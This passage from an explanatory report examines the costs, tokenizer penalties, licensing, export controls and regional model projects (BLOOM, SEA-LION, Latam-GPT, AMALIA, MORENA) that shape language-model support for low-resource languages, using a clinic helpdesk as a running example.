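The owner can also change the service. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Hakimov and colleagues cite, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30 per cent more tokens than earlier ones, which raises a team's bill unless the price per token falls. Anthropic does not publish the tokenizer, so the researchers had to get their counts from the company's token-counting service.

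Companies also retire old models. Burkert and colleagues use three closed models as judges and expect to replace them as they are withdrawn, so they store every translation for new judges to rescore. A clinic would similarly need to keep a set of labelled messages and test each new version on them before relying on it.

### What does it cost?

Companies usually charge per token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In July 2026, GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. An online service offered the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 for $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.35 per million written.

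The Kenyan helpdesk received about 1.1 million messages a month. If each message had 30 tokens, came with 300 tokens of English instructions and needed a 10-token answer, GPT-5.4 would cost about $1,070 a month and Gemma 4 about $29. If the messages were in a language that needed twice as many tokens, the GPT-5.4 bill would rise by only 8 per cent, because the instructions would still be in English.

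The difference is much larger for a chatbot that replies in the patient's language. Somide found that GPT-5's tokenizer used a median of 1.88 times as many tokens per word for African languages as for English, and 7.4 times as many for Amharic. A million English replies of 100 tokens each would cost $1,500. The same replies in Amharic would cost about $11,000 and take about seven times as long to generate. Somide adds that African organisations earn local currency but pay for these services in dollars, so a falling exchange rate raises their costs further.

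These penalties used to be worse. In *Double Jeopardy and Climate Impact in the Use of Large Language Models*, Solatorio, Stefanini Vicente and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 1.5 billion people, mostly in lower-middle-income countries, could pay four to six times as much as English speakers to use OpenAI's models. They called the combination of higher costs and poorer results "double jeopardy". Across all the models and languages in the study by Hakimov and colleagues, the median language other than English still cost 31 per cent more to run than English and scored 10 per cent lower. For Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as for English and reached 58 per cent of its English score.

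However, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an Amharic speaker facing a sevenfold price penalty would pay what an English speaker paid for the same ability about nine months earlier.

This may be too optimistic. Costs fall partly because small, cheap models catch up with older, larger ones, and they may not catch up equally in every language. On the medical questions, GPT-5 mini came within 5 points of GPT-5 in English but trailed it by 22 in Wolof, so a clinic working in Wolof might have to keep paying for the larger model.

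### Connections and devices

A closed model also needs an internet connection, but the patient doesn't always need one. If patients send ordinary text messages, only the clinic's computer has to reach the company's servers. But a health worker who wants to use a chatbot in a village without coverage needs a model that runs on the phone itself, which in practice means a released one.

A phone's memory limits how large that model can be. Miranda and colleagues report that phones typically have 6 to 12 gigabytes. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. At half a byte per parameter it needs 3.5 gigabytes and would fit, but several studies in the survey found that compression makes models worse in languages other than English. Developers can reduce this loss by using text in the target language to guide the compression.

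Battery life is another constraint. Even compressed models use several joules per token on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A phone battery holds about 54,000 joules, so at 5 joules per token a full charge would last for roughly 10,000 tokens. That is enough for about 100 English replies of 100 tokens each, or about 50 replies with the same content in a language that needs twice as many tokens.

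Few projects have dealt with both problems. Of the 232 papers in the survey, 36 describe deployed systems. Most papers on small devices cover a single language, and none of those that focus only on devices reports tests in more than ten languages.

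## What would releasing more models change?

A closed model may process the patients' messages well, but the clinic team can't change it, run it offline or keep using it after the owner retires it. Releasing more models would help with all three problems. A release can include anything from a single file of weights to everything the developers used, but a team adding a language needs only some of those materials.

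### What a team adding a language needs

| Part of the release | What it allows | Needed to add a language? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Splitting text as the model expects, and adding new tokens | Yes |
| Smaller versions of the model | Training on cheap hardware | Often |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Starting from an earlier point in pre-training | Helpful |
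| Training data | Seeing what the model has read, and limiting forgetting | A sample is usually enough |
| Training code | Repeating the pre-training | Only for training from scratch |

The base model is more useful here than the chatbot made from it, because post-training tends to do the most damage in languages with little text. The weight arithmetic that Zamir and colleagues used for Chichewa and Māori requires both the base model and the chatbot.

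With a smaller version, a team can train without LoRA, which is not well suited to learning a whole language. Ordinary training of a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. At 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, a plausible speed for such a card, one pass through 1 billion tokens would take about 28 hours. Training this version on the same 15 trillion tokens as an 8-billion-parameter model would add an eighth to the developer's costs, or about $185,000. However, a small model has less capacity for many languages.

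Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during pre-training. Developers usually adjust the weights by smaller and smaller amounts towards the end. A team that trains the finished model further has to make larger adjustments again, which can erase some of what the model has learned. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the final stage partly avoids this.

The original training data also helps limit forgetting, because the team can mix some of it with the new text. If original data made up a fifth of a 10-billion-token run, the team would need 2 billion tokens, or about one in every 7,500 of the original 15 trillion. A published sample would be enough, and ordinary web text in the same languages might do nearly as well. The complete data and code matter most to someone who can afford to repeat the pre-training and include the new language from the start.

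### What researchers asked for

The executive committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) appointed a working group to find ways to reduce the computing that research needs. In *Efficient NLP policy document*, Arase, Blunsom and colleagues (2021) warned that rising costs were excluding large parts of the community from experiments with the best models, and asked ACL members to comment on the group's draft.

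One of the policy's authors described its three recommendations at a seminar in June 2022. The notes appear in Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues' *Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning*:

- give reviewers and authors instructions on computing costs, and add a question to the review form
- make research on efficiency a permanent track at conferences
- use badges to encourage authors to submit code and data

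ACL approved the policy on 2 April 2022. That year EMNLP, one of the field's largest conferences, added an efficiency track. NAACL, the North American conference, awarded 175 badges for open code, 98 for trained models and 20 for results that others could reproduce. According to the seminar notes, the chairs of individual conferences could still ignore the policy, but ACL's *Conference Handbook* now lists it among the policies conferences must follow.

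The working group had also run the July 2021 survey on researchers' access to GPUs, in which about 76 per cent of respondents said that smaller versions of large models would benefit their work. Lee and colleagues report that, when asked what would encourage releases, 59.3 per cent of respondents wanted a visible mark on papers that release a model, 50.6 per cent wanted reviewers to give credit for a release, and 42.6 per cent wanted an award. Respondents could choose more than one answer. In twelve written responses, respondents proposed making release a condition of acceptance.

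Some later rules match what survey respondents wanted, though the survey may not have prompted them. Of the respondents, 83.7 per cent wanted reviewers to justify requests for more experiments. The guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, now require this when a reviewer considers an extra comparison essential. Under the guidelines, reviewers should also check that authors state the terms for releasing a model or dataset. ACL's awards policy includes a prize for new resources such as datasets, and lets conferences add one for work on languages with limited data.

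These incentives work on people who need to publish papers. They may persuade a university group to upload a model it has already trained, but a badge matters little to a company deciding whether to release a model that cost millions of dollars. The three recommendations also did not mention languages, so a researcher could earn a badge for releasing another English model.

### Who releases models now

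Companies have since released many small models for their own reasons. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models on Hugging Face. The table shows these models' total downloads by where the developer is headquartered.

| Region | By March 2025 | By March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
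| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and it was the starting point for 69 per cent of the new fine-tuned models and other adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026.

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. The small models that respondents asked for in 2021 are now available, largely from one Chinese company.

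But downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated tests download small models repeatedly, while a cloud provider may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted at most one download of each model per user per day, and their main comparison included only models less than a year old. Their study also covers models for images, speech and video.

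By this count, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers had 15.8 per cent. Most of the other downloads were of models from independent users and international online groups, many of whom adapt or compress other developers' models. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had about twice Qwen's share in this count, whereas Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead. Repeated automatic downloads of Qwen's small models may explain part of the difference. Both studies found that China took the lead in 2025, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the counting method.

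Lambert and Brand also compare each model with others of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after *t* days / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size group after *t* days

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. American developers can therefore still produce very popular models, although gpt-oss-120b had few strong rivals of its size. Developers have also changed starting models quickly. Models from Mistral, a French company, were the basis for 57 per cent of new adaptations in December 2023, and Meta's models were the basis for 44 per cent in August 2024.

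### China's draft export controls

If most new adaptations start from one country's models, that country's government can affect what people elsewhere are able to build. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026 between Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

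On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents used in defence or core government work. A general multilingual model is unlikely to fall into either category. Other technologies on the list would need an export licence.

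China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would give new open-source exports a simpler licensing process, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list of controlled technologies is not yet final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some transfers have required advance registration since the day the draft came out.

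The clinic team could therefore keep using any Qwen model it has already downloaded, but it might not get future ones, because officials can delay or refuse even a simpler licence. Missing an upgrade can mean worse results, as the findings for Llama in Portuguese suggest.

The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could therefore avoid the licensing process by keeping a new model's weights in China and selling access abroad. That would be enough for people who only want to use the model, but not for a team that needs to add tokens or train it further.

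Countries that import models may also restrict their use. The Trivium China Podcast reported in July 2026 that the US government was moving to limit domestic use of Chinese open models. If such limits ever covered research funded by the US National Science Foundation, some projects on African languages might have to start from a different model.

A team that has kept its data can manage the loss of one supplier, provided others still release models that handle the language reasonably well. An adapter trained for Qwen does not fit Google's Gemma, so the team would have to repeat its training, but a small adaptation takes little computing. The team can reuse its text and labelled messages, which took far more work to prepare.

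### Does another English model help?

Another model trained mainly on English does little for most other languages unless a team adapts it. Developers could help more by including extra languages in the models they already plan to release, at little extra computing cost. Adding 1,000 languages with 5 million words each would require 15 billion tokens at three tokens per word, or 0.1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training run. One pass through this text would add about $1,500 to the $1.5 million cost of pre-training, and ten passes would add $15,000.

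Five million words of text will not produce a fluent model, but they would give later teams a better start than no text. The Apertus developers have already done something similar. Collecting and checking the text is much harder than training on it.

### Licences that limit use

A team may be able to download a model but not be allowed to use it as planned. A non-commercial licence might allow a university to adapt a model but prevent a private clinic from using the result. Other licences ban particular applications or require anyone who shares an adapted version to pass on the original terms.

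Longpre and colleagues found that models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2 per cent of downloads in 2025, up from 17.3 per cent in 2022 and earlier. For a careful organisation such as a hospital, a missing licence is often worse than a strict one, because its lawyers may refuse to approve a model with no stated terms. Models that require users to accept conditions or share personal details before downloading made up another 3.6 per cent.

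Licences allowing open use fell by only about a tenth in Longpre and colleagues' table, although they call the decline steep. Developers have become much more secretive about training data. Models whose training data was disclosed and available made up 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 and earlier, but just under 40 per cent by 2025. When training data isn't disclosed, a team has to test a model to find out whether it has learned any of the language they need.

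### Weights that nobody can recall

An owner can close a criminal's account on a closed model but cannot delete released weights from the criminal's computer. Released weights therefore stay available to the clinic team if export rules change, but also to anyone who misuses them. Fine-tuning is as cheap for criminals as it is for clinics, and a small set of examples can undo much of a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. This is a strong argument against releasing the most capable models.

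The risk of misuse is a weaker argument against releasing the small models that most language projects need. Someone looking for help with a cyberattack would use the strongest model available, in English or Chinese, and would gain nothing from a 2-billion-parameter model that sorts messages in Igbo. A developer worried about misuse can also keep a large model closed and release a smaller version, which many teams could still build on.

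Scams and propaganda in the language are a more realistic danger. Poor machine translation makes it harder for outsiders to write convincing messages in a small language, and releasing a fluent model would remove that obstacle. Social media companies often have no working moderation in such languages. Scammers could start using the model immediately. Speakers could use it to build a filter, but someone would have to fund and maintain it.

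### Communities that want a say over their data

Some communities do not want their recordings and texts to be free for everyone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, has collected recordings of Māori speech and used them to build speech recognition. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, the broadcaster acts as a guardian of the data and does not claim to own it. Organisations that want access must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori people.

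Two African licences set different terms depending on where the user is. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, which came out of work at the University of Pretoria, users in Africa and other developing countries get broad rights, while users elsewhere are asked to share benefits with the communities that supplied the data. The Esethu licence, first used for a collection of Xhosa speech, lets African organisations use data freely but charges commercial users from outside the continent a fee, which is meant to pay for more data.

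These terms address a fair complaint that speakers who give away recordings may later have to buy a product made from them, from a company that paid them nothing. But a developer assembling text in 1,000 languages is unlikely to negotiate 1,000 agreements and may leave out the languages that require one. The licences also cover only the material their holders control. Zamir and colleagues, for example, built their Māori model largely from text on the public web.

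Enforcement is difficult too. If a company trains on the recordings without permission and publishes the weights, the community may win in court but cannot get every copy back.

A community can use a released model without making its own data public. It can download the weights, train them further on its own computers, and then decide whether to share the result, sell access to it or keep it private.

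## What have shared computing, data and regional projects delivered?

Few teams can pay for pre-training, and companies often see no profit in a small language. One remedy, which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum proposed in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), is a government-funded computing cloud open to all academic researchers. Developing one of their own models, including all its trial runs, had taken the equivalent of 58 GPUs running for 172 days. They estimated that buying those GPUs would cost about $145,000 plus electricity, roughly half the price of renting them, and later projects could reuse them.

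### Public computing since 2019

In Europe, the EuroHPC partnership runs supercomputers in several countries, including Finland, Italy and Spain, and researchers can apply for free time on them. France and Switzerland also have large national machines. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers at American institutions computing time and cloud credits, some donated by companies. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission subsidises the rental of GPUs in private data centres. By 2025 it had lined up about 38,000 of them at less than a dollar an hour for the user.

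Africa had no public scheme of this size in 2025. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing serves universities, but many African language projects depend on rented machines or on credits from foreign companies. Latin America has more processing capacity. According to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), Brazil has 92 per cent of it, and only Brazil and Colombia have budgets for their national AI strategies.

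These schemes mostly serve people who work in the country or region that funds them, so a clinic in Kenya could not apply to most of them. A partner abroad can sometimes provide access. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 23,000 questions about Latin American culture. Several of the researchers work in Chile, but the project used a French public supercomputer through Inria, France's computing research institute.

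### BLOOM, the first large test

The same French centre had already hosted the first large attempt at a shared multilingual model. In 2021 and 2022, about a thousand volunteer researchers in the BigScience project planned and trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. French research agencies gave them computing time worth an estimated €3 million. *Advancing Equitable AI* (2025) reports that BLOOM was trained on 1.5 terabytes of text in 46 languages.

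The volunteers chose to include 20 Niger-Congo languages, such as Igbo, Zulu and Wolof. But these languages together made up only about 0.03 per cent of the text, and Igbo about 0.001 per cent. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, so roughly 4 million of them were Igbo, a tenth of what Cruz and Cheng had collected for Filipino in 2019.

BLOOM's tokenizer has aged better than the rest of the model. Somide ranks it third of 11 for African languages in 2026, behind Gemma 4 and Llama 4. For African languages in Latin script, it averages 1.77 times the English figure, better than Gemma 4's 1.99. For those in other scripts, it averages 6.98, against 4.67 for Gemma 4, probably in large part because BLOOM's list of languages left out Amharic. The early choice of languages therefore had a lasting effect on how well the tokenizer fits them, but a few million tokens of training data were too few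 for the model to learn to write them well. BigScience was a temporary project and never produced a second BLOOM.

### Five projects compared

Later projects have mostly been regional, and several began with a model that somebody else had already trained.

| Project | Starting point | Training tokens | Languages | Cost or computing | Main funder | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022), 176 billion parameters | Random weights | 366 billion | 46 | About €3 million of computing | French state | Open, with banned uses |
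| SEA-LION, first version (2023), up to 7 billion | Random weights | 980 billion | 11 | Part of a S$70 million programme | Singapore's government | MIT, a permissive licence |
| Latam-GPT (2026), 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 300 billion | 3 | $550,000 | CENIA and a development bank | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
| AMALIA (2026), 9 billion | EuroLLM-9B | 107 billion | Mainly European Portuguese | About 26,000 GPU-hours | Portugal's recovery plan | "Fully open", say its developers |
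| MORENA (2026), 1.5 billion | Random weights | Not reported | 14 | About $40,000 of computing | Vambo AI, a start-up | Open weights |

The costs are not strictly comparable. Two of them cover only computing, and Singapore's programme paid for more than SEA-LION.

### Does Latam-GPT's budget add up?

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated Latam-GPT, and President Gabriel Boric launched it on 10 February 2026. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that it cost $550,000, mostly funded by CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America. Tech Policy Press' *latamgpt navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* splits this into about $300,000 and $250,000 and calls it initial funding, so the total cost may have been higher.

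Before Latam-GPT was released, Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) described it as having about 50 billion parameters. The released model has 70 billion because the team built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on regional text.

By the formula C = 6ND, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 1.26 × 10²³ operations. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides by the leader of the project's pre-training team, gives the same number. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this would take 87,500 GPU-hours and cost about $258,000 at $2.95 an hour. Florez puts the computing cost at $360,000, which works out at $4.11 an hour. The team used Nvidia's H200, a faster and more expensive chip than the H100, so the higher price is plausible.

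The slides also say that 128 GPUs would need six days, which is too short. To finish in those 18,432 GPU-hours, each chip would have to perform 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about twice what an H200 can reach in ordinary 16-bit training. The estimate seems to use Nvidia's headline speed for the chip, which applies only when half the weights are zero or when the calculations use lower precision. At the speed assumed above, 128 GPUs would take about 28 days.

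So $550,000 covers the computing if the run goes well. At the pace of the larger Apertus model's continued pre-training, the computing alone would have cost about $645,000. Even on Florez's figures, only $190,000 remains for everything else. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* counts nearly 200 specialists and more than 60 institutions, which would leave less than $1,000 per specialist. Universities, libraries and ministries must have paid for most of the work through ordinary salaries. Another region copying the project would need partners willing to do the same.

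### What Latam-GPT gained and lost

The weights came out at the end of May, more than three months after the launch, without test results, so Vladimir Araujo (2026) ran an independent comparison in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. Araujo knows some of the team but did not work on the model. The table shows scores out of 100 for tests in Spanish and for CHOCLO, a set of 104,847 questions about Latin American food, places, traditions and public figures.

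| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Latin American knowledge (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |

Latam-GPT knows slightly more about the region than Llama but does much worse at general reasoning. Its 1.9-point lead on CHOCLO is far too large to be chance, given the number of questions, but few users would notice it. CHOCLO also comes from the Latam-GPT project, and an AI model judged the answers. On medical exam questions, Latam-GPT and Llama scored about the same.

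Araujo blames the losses on catastrophic forgetting, which the developers also saw. Florez reports that accuracy on MMLU, a similar set of exam questions, fell from 73 to 63 per cent during continued pre-training. The team tried making smaller adjustments to the weights and mixing science and mathematics text back into the training data. But forgetting may not explain the whole gap in Araujo's results. The project had fine-tuned Latam-GPT, and Araujo does not say whether the Llama in the comparison was the base model or Meta's chatbot. If it was the chatbot, Meta's much more extensive post-training could explain part of its lead.

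The two newer models have less than half as many parameters as Latam-GPT but easily beat it on the general tests. Araujo concludes that the project's text and test questions will stay useful for longer than its weights, and suggests that the region might do better to collect data than to train models. Developers could store local knowledge in a database and insert the relevant passages into a prompt, which works with any model. This approach is convincing for Spanish and Portuguese, which every large model handles well. It would help much less with a language such as Mapudungun, spoken by the Mapuche of Chile and Argentina, because a model can only make good use of a passage if it handles the language well.

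The text was also the part the project had not yet released. According to the model card, as copied on Hugging Face by the user StudioRose95, the 297-billion-token corpus and a technical report would be released "soon". The card also lists Meta's licence, which allows commercial use but requires adapted models to carry Llama's name. The project therefore could not choose its own licence terms, although it was meant to make the region less dependent on foreign technology.

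Results were similar for PatagonIA, another regional model, which specialises in Chilean Spanish. Karmim and colleagues tested it in Spanish on their questions about Latin America, and it got 82.0 per cent right, compared with 83.9 for Mistral's medium-sized general model and 85.4 for its large one. (They write that PatagonIA failed to beat GPT-4.1-mini, but in their table it is half a point ahead.) They had no scores yet for Latam-GPT. Every model they tested did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, which supports the project's complaint that general models are weaker on the region.

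### AMALIA and the Portuguese of Portugal

Portuguese speakers in Portugal can choose from many models, but most write Brazilian Portuguese. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) describe how they adapted EuroLLM-9B, an EU-funded model for European languages, to European Portuguese. They repeated the last phase of the model's pre-training with a different mixture of data, then fine-tuned it on instructions and on pairs of better and worse answers.

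Their main new source was Arquivo.pt, Portugal's public web archive. They copied 195 terabytes of stored pages, removed Brazilian sites, duplicates, personal data and poor-quality text, and kept 5.8 billion tokens, only about 5 per cent of the 107 billion in the mixture. The rest came from EuroLLM's original data, longer documents, code and artificial examples.

| Model | Writes European Portuguese when asked | Written answers in national Portuguese exams | School mathematics |
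|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 70.5 | 56.1 | 52.5 |
| AMALIA-9B | 95.9 | 66.0 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.9 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

AMALIA improved on its starting model in both Portuguese tests without getting worse at mathematics, avoiding the losses seen in Latam-GPT. Keeping EuroLLM's original data in the mixture probably helped. But the developers changed the pre-training data and the fine-tuning together, so it is hard to tell how much the archive contributed. Qwen3 gave better exam answers while writing mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, and Gemma 3 did well on all three tests. The developers had used a larger Gemma 3 to write many of AMALIA's training examples.

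Pre-training took 80 hours on 256 H100s at Barcelona's public supercomputing centre, or about 20,500 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning brought the total to about 26,000. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, this would have cost about $77,000. The cost formula predicts only 4,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, a fifth of the actual figure. Part of the difference comes from training on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, since attention requires a lot of computation at that length.

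Other researchers have since collected 41 billion tokens from the European Portuguese web (*Fine PT-PT Web*, 2026), seven times as many as AMALIA's developers took from the archive.

### SEA-LION changes its method

Singapore's SEA-LION has run the longest of the regional projects. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first version from scratch for 11 languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Burmese and Khmer, and released it in 2023. In 2024 it switched to continued pre-training, first on Meta's Llama 3 and then on Google's Gemma 2. Later versions also build on Alibaba's Qwen.

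The project gave up training from scratch, although it could afford to continue, because general models were improving so quickly that a new model of its own would soon have fallen behind. Instead, the team could reuse its text with a better starting model every few months. This fits the crossover that Longpre and colleagues found, since few Southeast Asian languages have the hundreds of billions of tokens that would make a new model the better choice. The decision also leaves the project dependent on American and Chinese companies continuing to release their weights.

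AI Singapore reports results for its SEA-LION models mainly on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages that it maintains itself. These tests are useful to anyone choosing a model for Thai or Burmese, but independent tests would be better evidence of how much SEA-LION adds.

### MORENA, trained from scratch for $40,000

Vambo AI, a South African start-up, took the opposite route. Its model MORENA supports Shona, Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Xhosa, Kinyarwanda, Setswana, Afrikaans, Ndebele and Nigerian Pidgin, plus English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). The model was out by 23 September, when Udinmwen (2026) covered it for TechRadar in *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*.

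The company's main result is a score in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts text:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / B

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes. Lower values are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fair between models that split text into tokens differently.

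*非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the TechRadar story, gives MORENA's score as 1.408, ahead of the 25 other models tested. Gemma 3 needed 1.39 times as many tokens as MORENA for the same African text. MORENA also beat Lugha-Llama-8B in eight of its twelve African languages, with a fifth of the parameters. This comparison is stronger than the one with Gemma because Lugha-Llama is a Llama model further trained on African text. The corpus used for that training covers 16 African languages, according to Princeton's *Lugha-Llama*.

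All these results come from the developer. Predicting text well is only a first step towards answering questions or sorting messages, and Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning the model before use. The model could still suit the clinic team, because at 1.5 billion parameters it is cheap to fine-tune, and one version runs on a laptop without a GPU or an internet connection.

MORENA used about 22,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's older A100 chips. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, the model could have processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 80 billion per language if the developers divided them equally. Longpre and colleagues' collection had only 770 million tokens of Swahili, one of the better-supplied African languages. Either English and French made up much of the training text, or the model processed the African text many times.

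MORENA is only one and a half times the size of *Aura-1B*, a model with 1 billion parameters that its developers trained from scratch for 21 African languages. The company's co-founder Isheanesu Misi says that MORENA is the largest open African model trained from scratch and more than three times the size of the next, but Misi may be comparing it with InkubaLM, a South African model with 0.4 billion parameters.

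### Shared text

Most of these projects depend on text that someone else collected. The EU-funded High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT) project takes web pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, identifies their language, removes duplicates and publishes the result openly. Its third release, in 2025, has about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages. The project has also trained small single-language models for dozens of these languages. A university that wants text in Icelandic or Swahili can download it without first processing petabytes of web pages.

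Sorting pages by language is harder for African languages. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, says that existing tools often label African text as English or French, so the text never reaches the right collection. GSMA and the French company Pleias have released CommonLingua, an open tool that recognises 334 languages, 61 of them African. It identifies the language correctly 83 per cent of the time, more than 10 percentage points better than earlier tools.

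Better sorting can only recover text that is already online. LINGUA Africa pays people to create new resources. In August 2026 it chose 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages, with uses in health, farming and justice (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). It is too early for results, but tying each dataset to a use should make it more likely that somebody needs it. A health project, for example, might produce the kind of labelled messages that the clinic team has to collect by hand.

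### Why text can be scarcer than computing

For a language with 5 million words of text online, training an 8-billion-parameter model on all of it ten times costs about $15 in computing, so free supercomputer access would save a team very little.

If the team wants another million words and gets them by transcribing recordings, it needs about 111 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. At six hours of work per hour of speech, transcription would take 667 hours and cost about $6,700 at $10 an hour. Training on the new text for ten passes would cost about $3 in computing. The transcription would therefore cost more than 2,000 times as much as the training, excluding travel, recording and checking.

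Basque has far more text than this but is still limited by data. HiTZ, a research centre at the University of the Basque Country, built *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8* from Llama 3.1 70B with a Basque corpus of 4.2 billion tokens. By the formula, one pass through that corpus takes about 1,200 GPU-hours and costs about $3,600. Latam-GPT's developers had 70 times as many tokens for a model of the same size, but if the Basque team received 70 times as much computing, it would have no new Basque text to train on.

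Computing remains the main obstacle for languages with a great deal of text. *ALIA 40b* describes a 40-billion-parameter model trained from random weights on 9.37 trillion tokens of code and text in 35 European languages. The formula gives an estimate of about 1.6 million GPU-hours for this training, or $4.6 million at commercial rates. A public supercomputer makes such a project possible, but most of the languages that benefit already have schools, newspapers and state support.

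### What does each language cost?

Average spending per language is a misleading measure of these projects. MORENA's $40,000 averages about $2,900 for each of its 14 languages, and BLOOM's €3 million averages about €65,000 for each of its 46, but BLOOM spent almost nothing on Igbo and a great deal on English, which supplied about 30 per cent of its text. The average makes even less sense for Latam-GPT, because Llama could already write Spanish, Portuguese and English.

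The cases with one target language are more informative. Computing would cost a few thousand dollars per pass through the corpus for the Basque model and about $77,000 for AMALIA. Salaries would cost much more in both cases. AMALIA's report has 22 authors, and employing them for even a few months would cost more than the computing.

### After the launch

A model still needs maintenance after its grant runs out. Portugal paid for AMALIA from its Recovery and Resilience Plan, a temporary programme the EU financed after the pandemic. Boric left office a month after launching Latam-GPT. The weights still came out under the next government, but Tech Policy Press warns that changes of government in Latin America often interrupt science projects, and Brookings doubts that the region's institutions can keep up the commitment. CENIA plans to train later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer at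 the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. That machine costs eight times the model's reported budget, and running it will require money for electricity and staff every year.

SEA-LION has had steady funding from a single government and has kept releasing new versions. Brookings similarly concludes that projects across several countries succeed when they have central management and substantial resources.

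Latam-GPT shows little sign so far of being widely used. In July 2026, LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads of the model, while a small 55-million-parameter tool from the same team had nearly 2,000. Download counts exclude people who use the model through a hosting service, and Featherless' *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) shows that at least one company lists it. The model's size is another obstacle, since the weights alone need about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than most hospitals or town councils have. Dawn reports that Digevo, a Chilean company, plans to use the model to build customer service for airlines and shops, and Brookings reports that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services.

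### Who was still left out

Regional projects tend to begin with their region's largest languages. Latam-GPT's model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English, although Brookings and Araujo both mention Indigenous languages in its training text. Quechua and Guarani, each with millions of speakers, are not yet listed. MORENA covers no language written in the Ethiopic script, so it omits Amharic, as BLOOM did, but *Aura-1B* includes it.

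LINGUA Africa reaches further, but its languages have more than 500 million speakers in total, or about 10 million each on average, while most of Africa's around 2,000 languages have far fewer. Its sign languages are an exception to the usual pattern, since they have no everyday written form and a text collection such as HPLT's cannot help with them.

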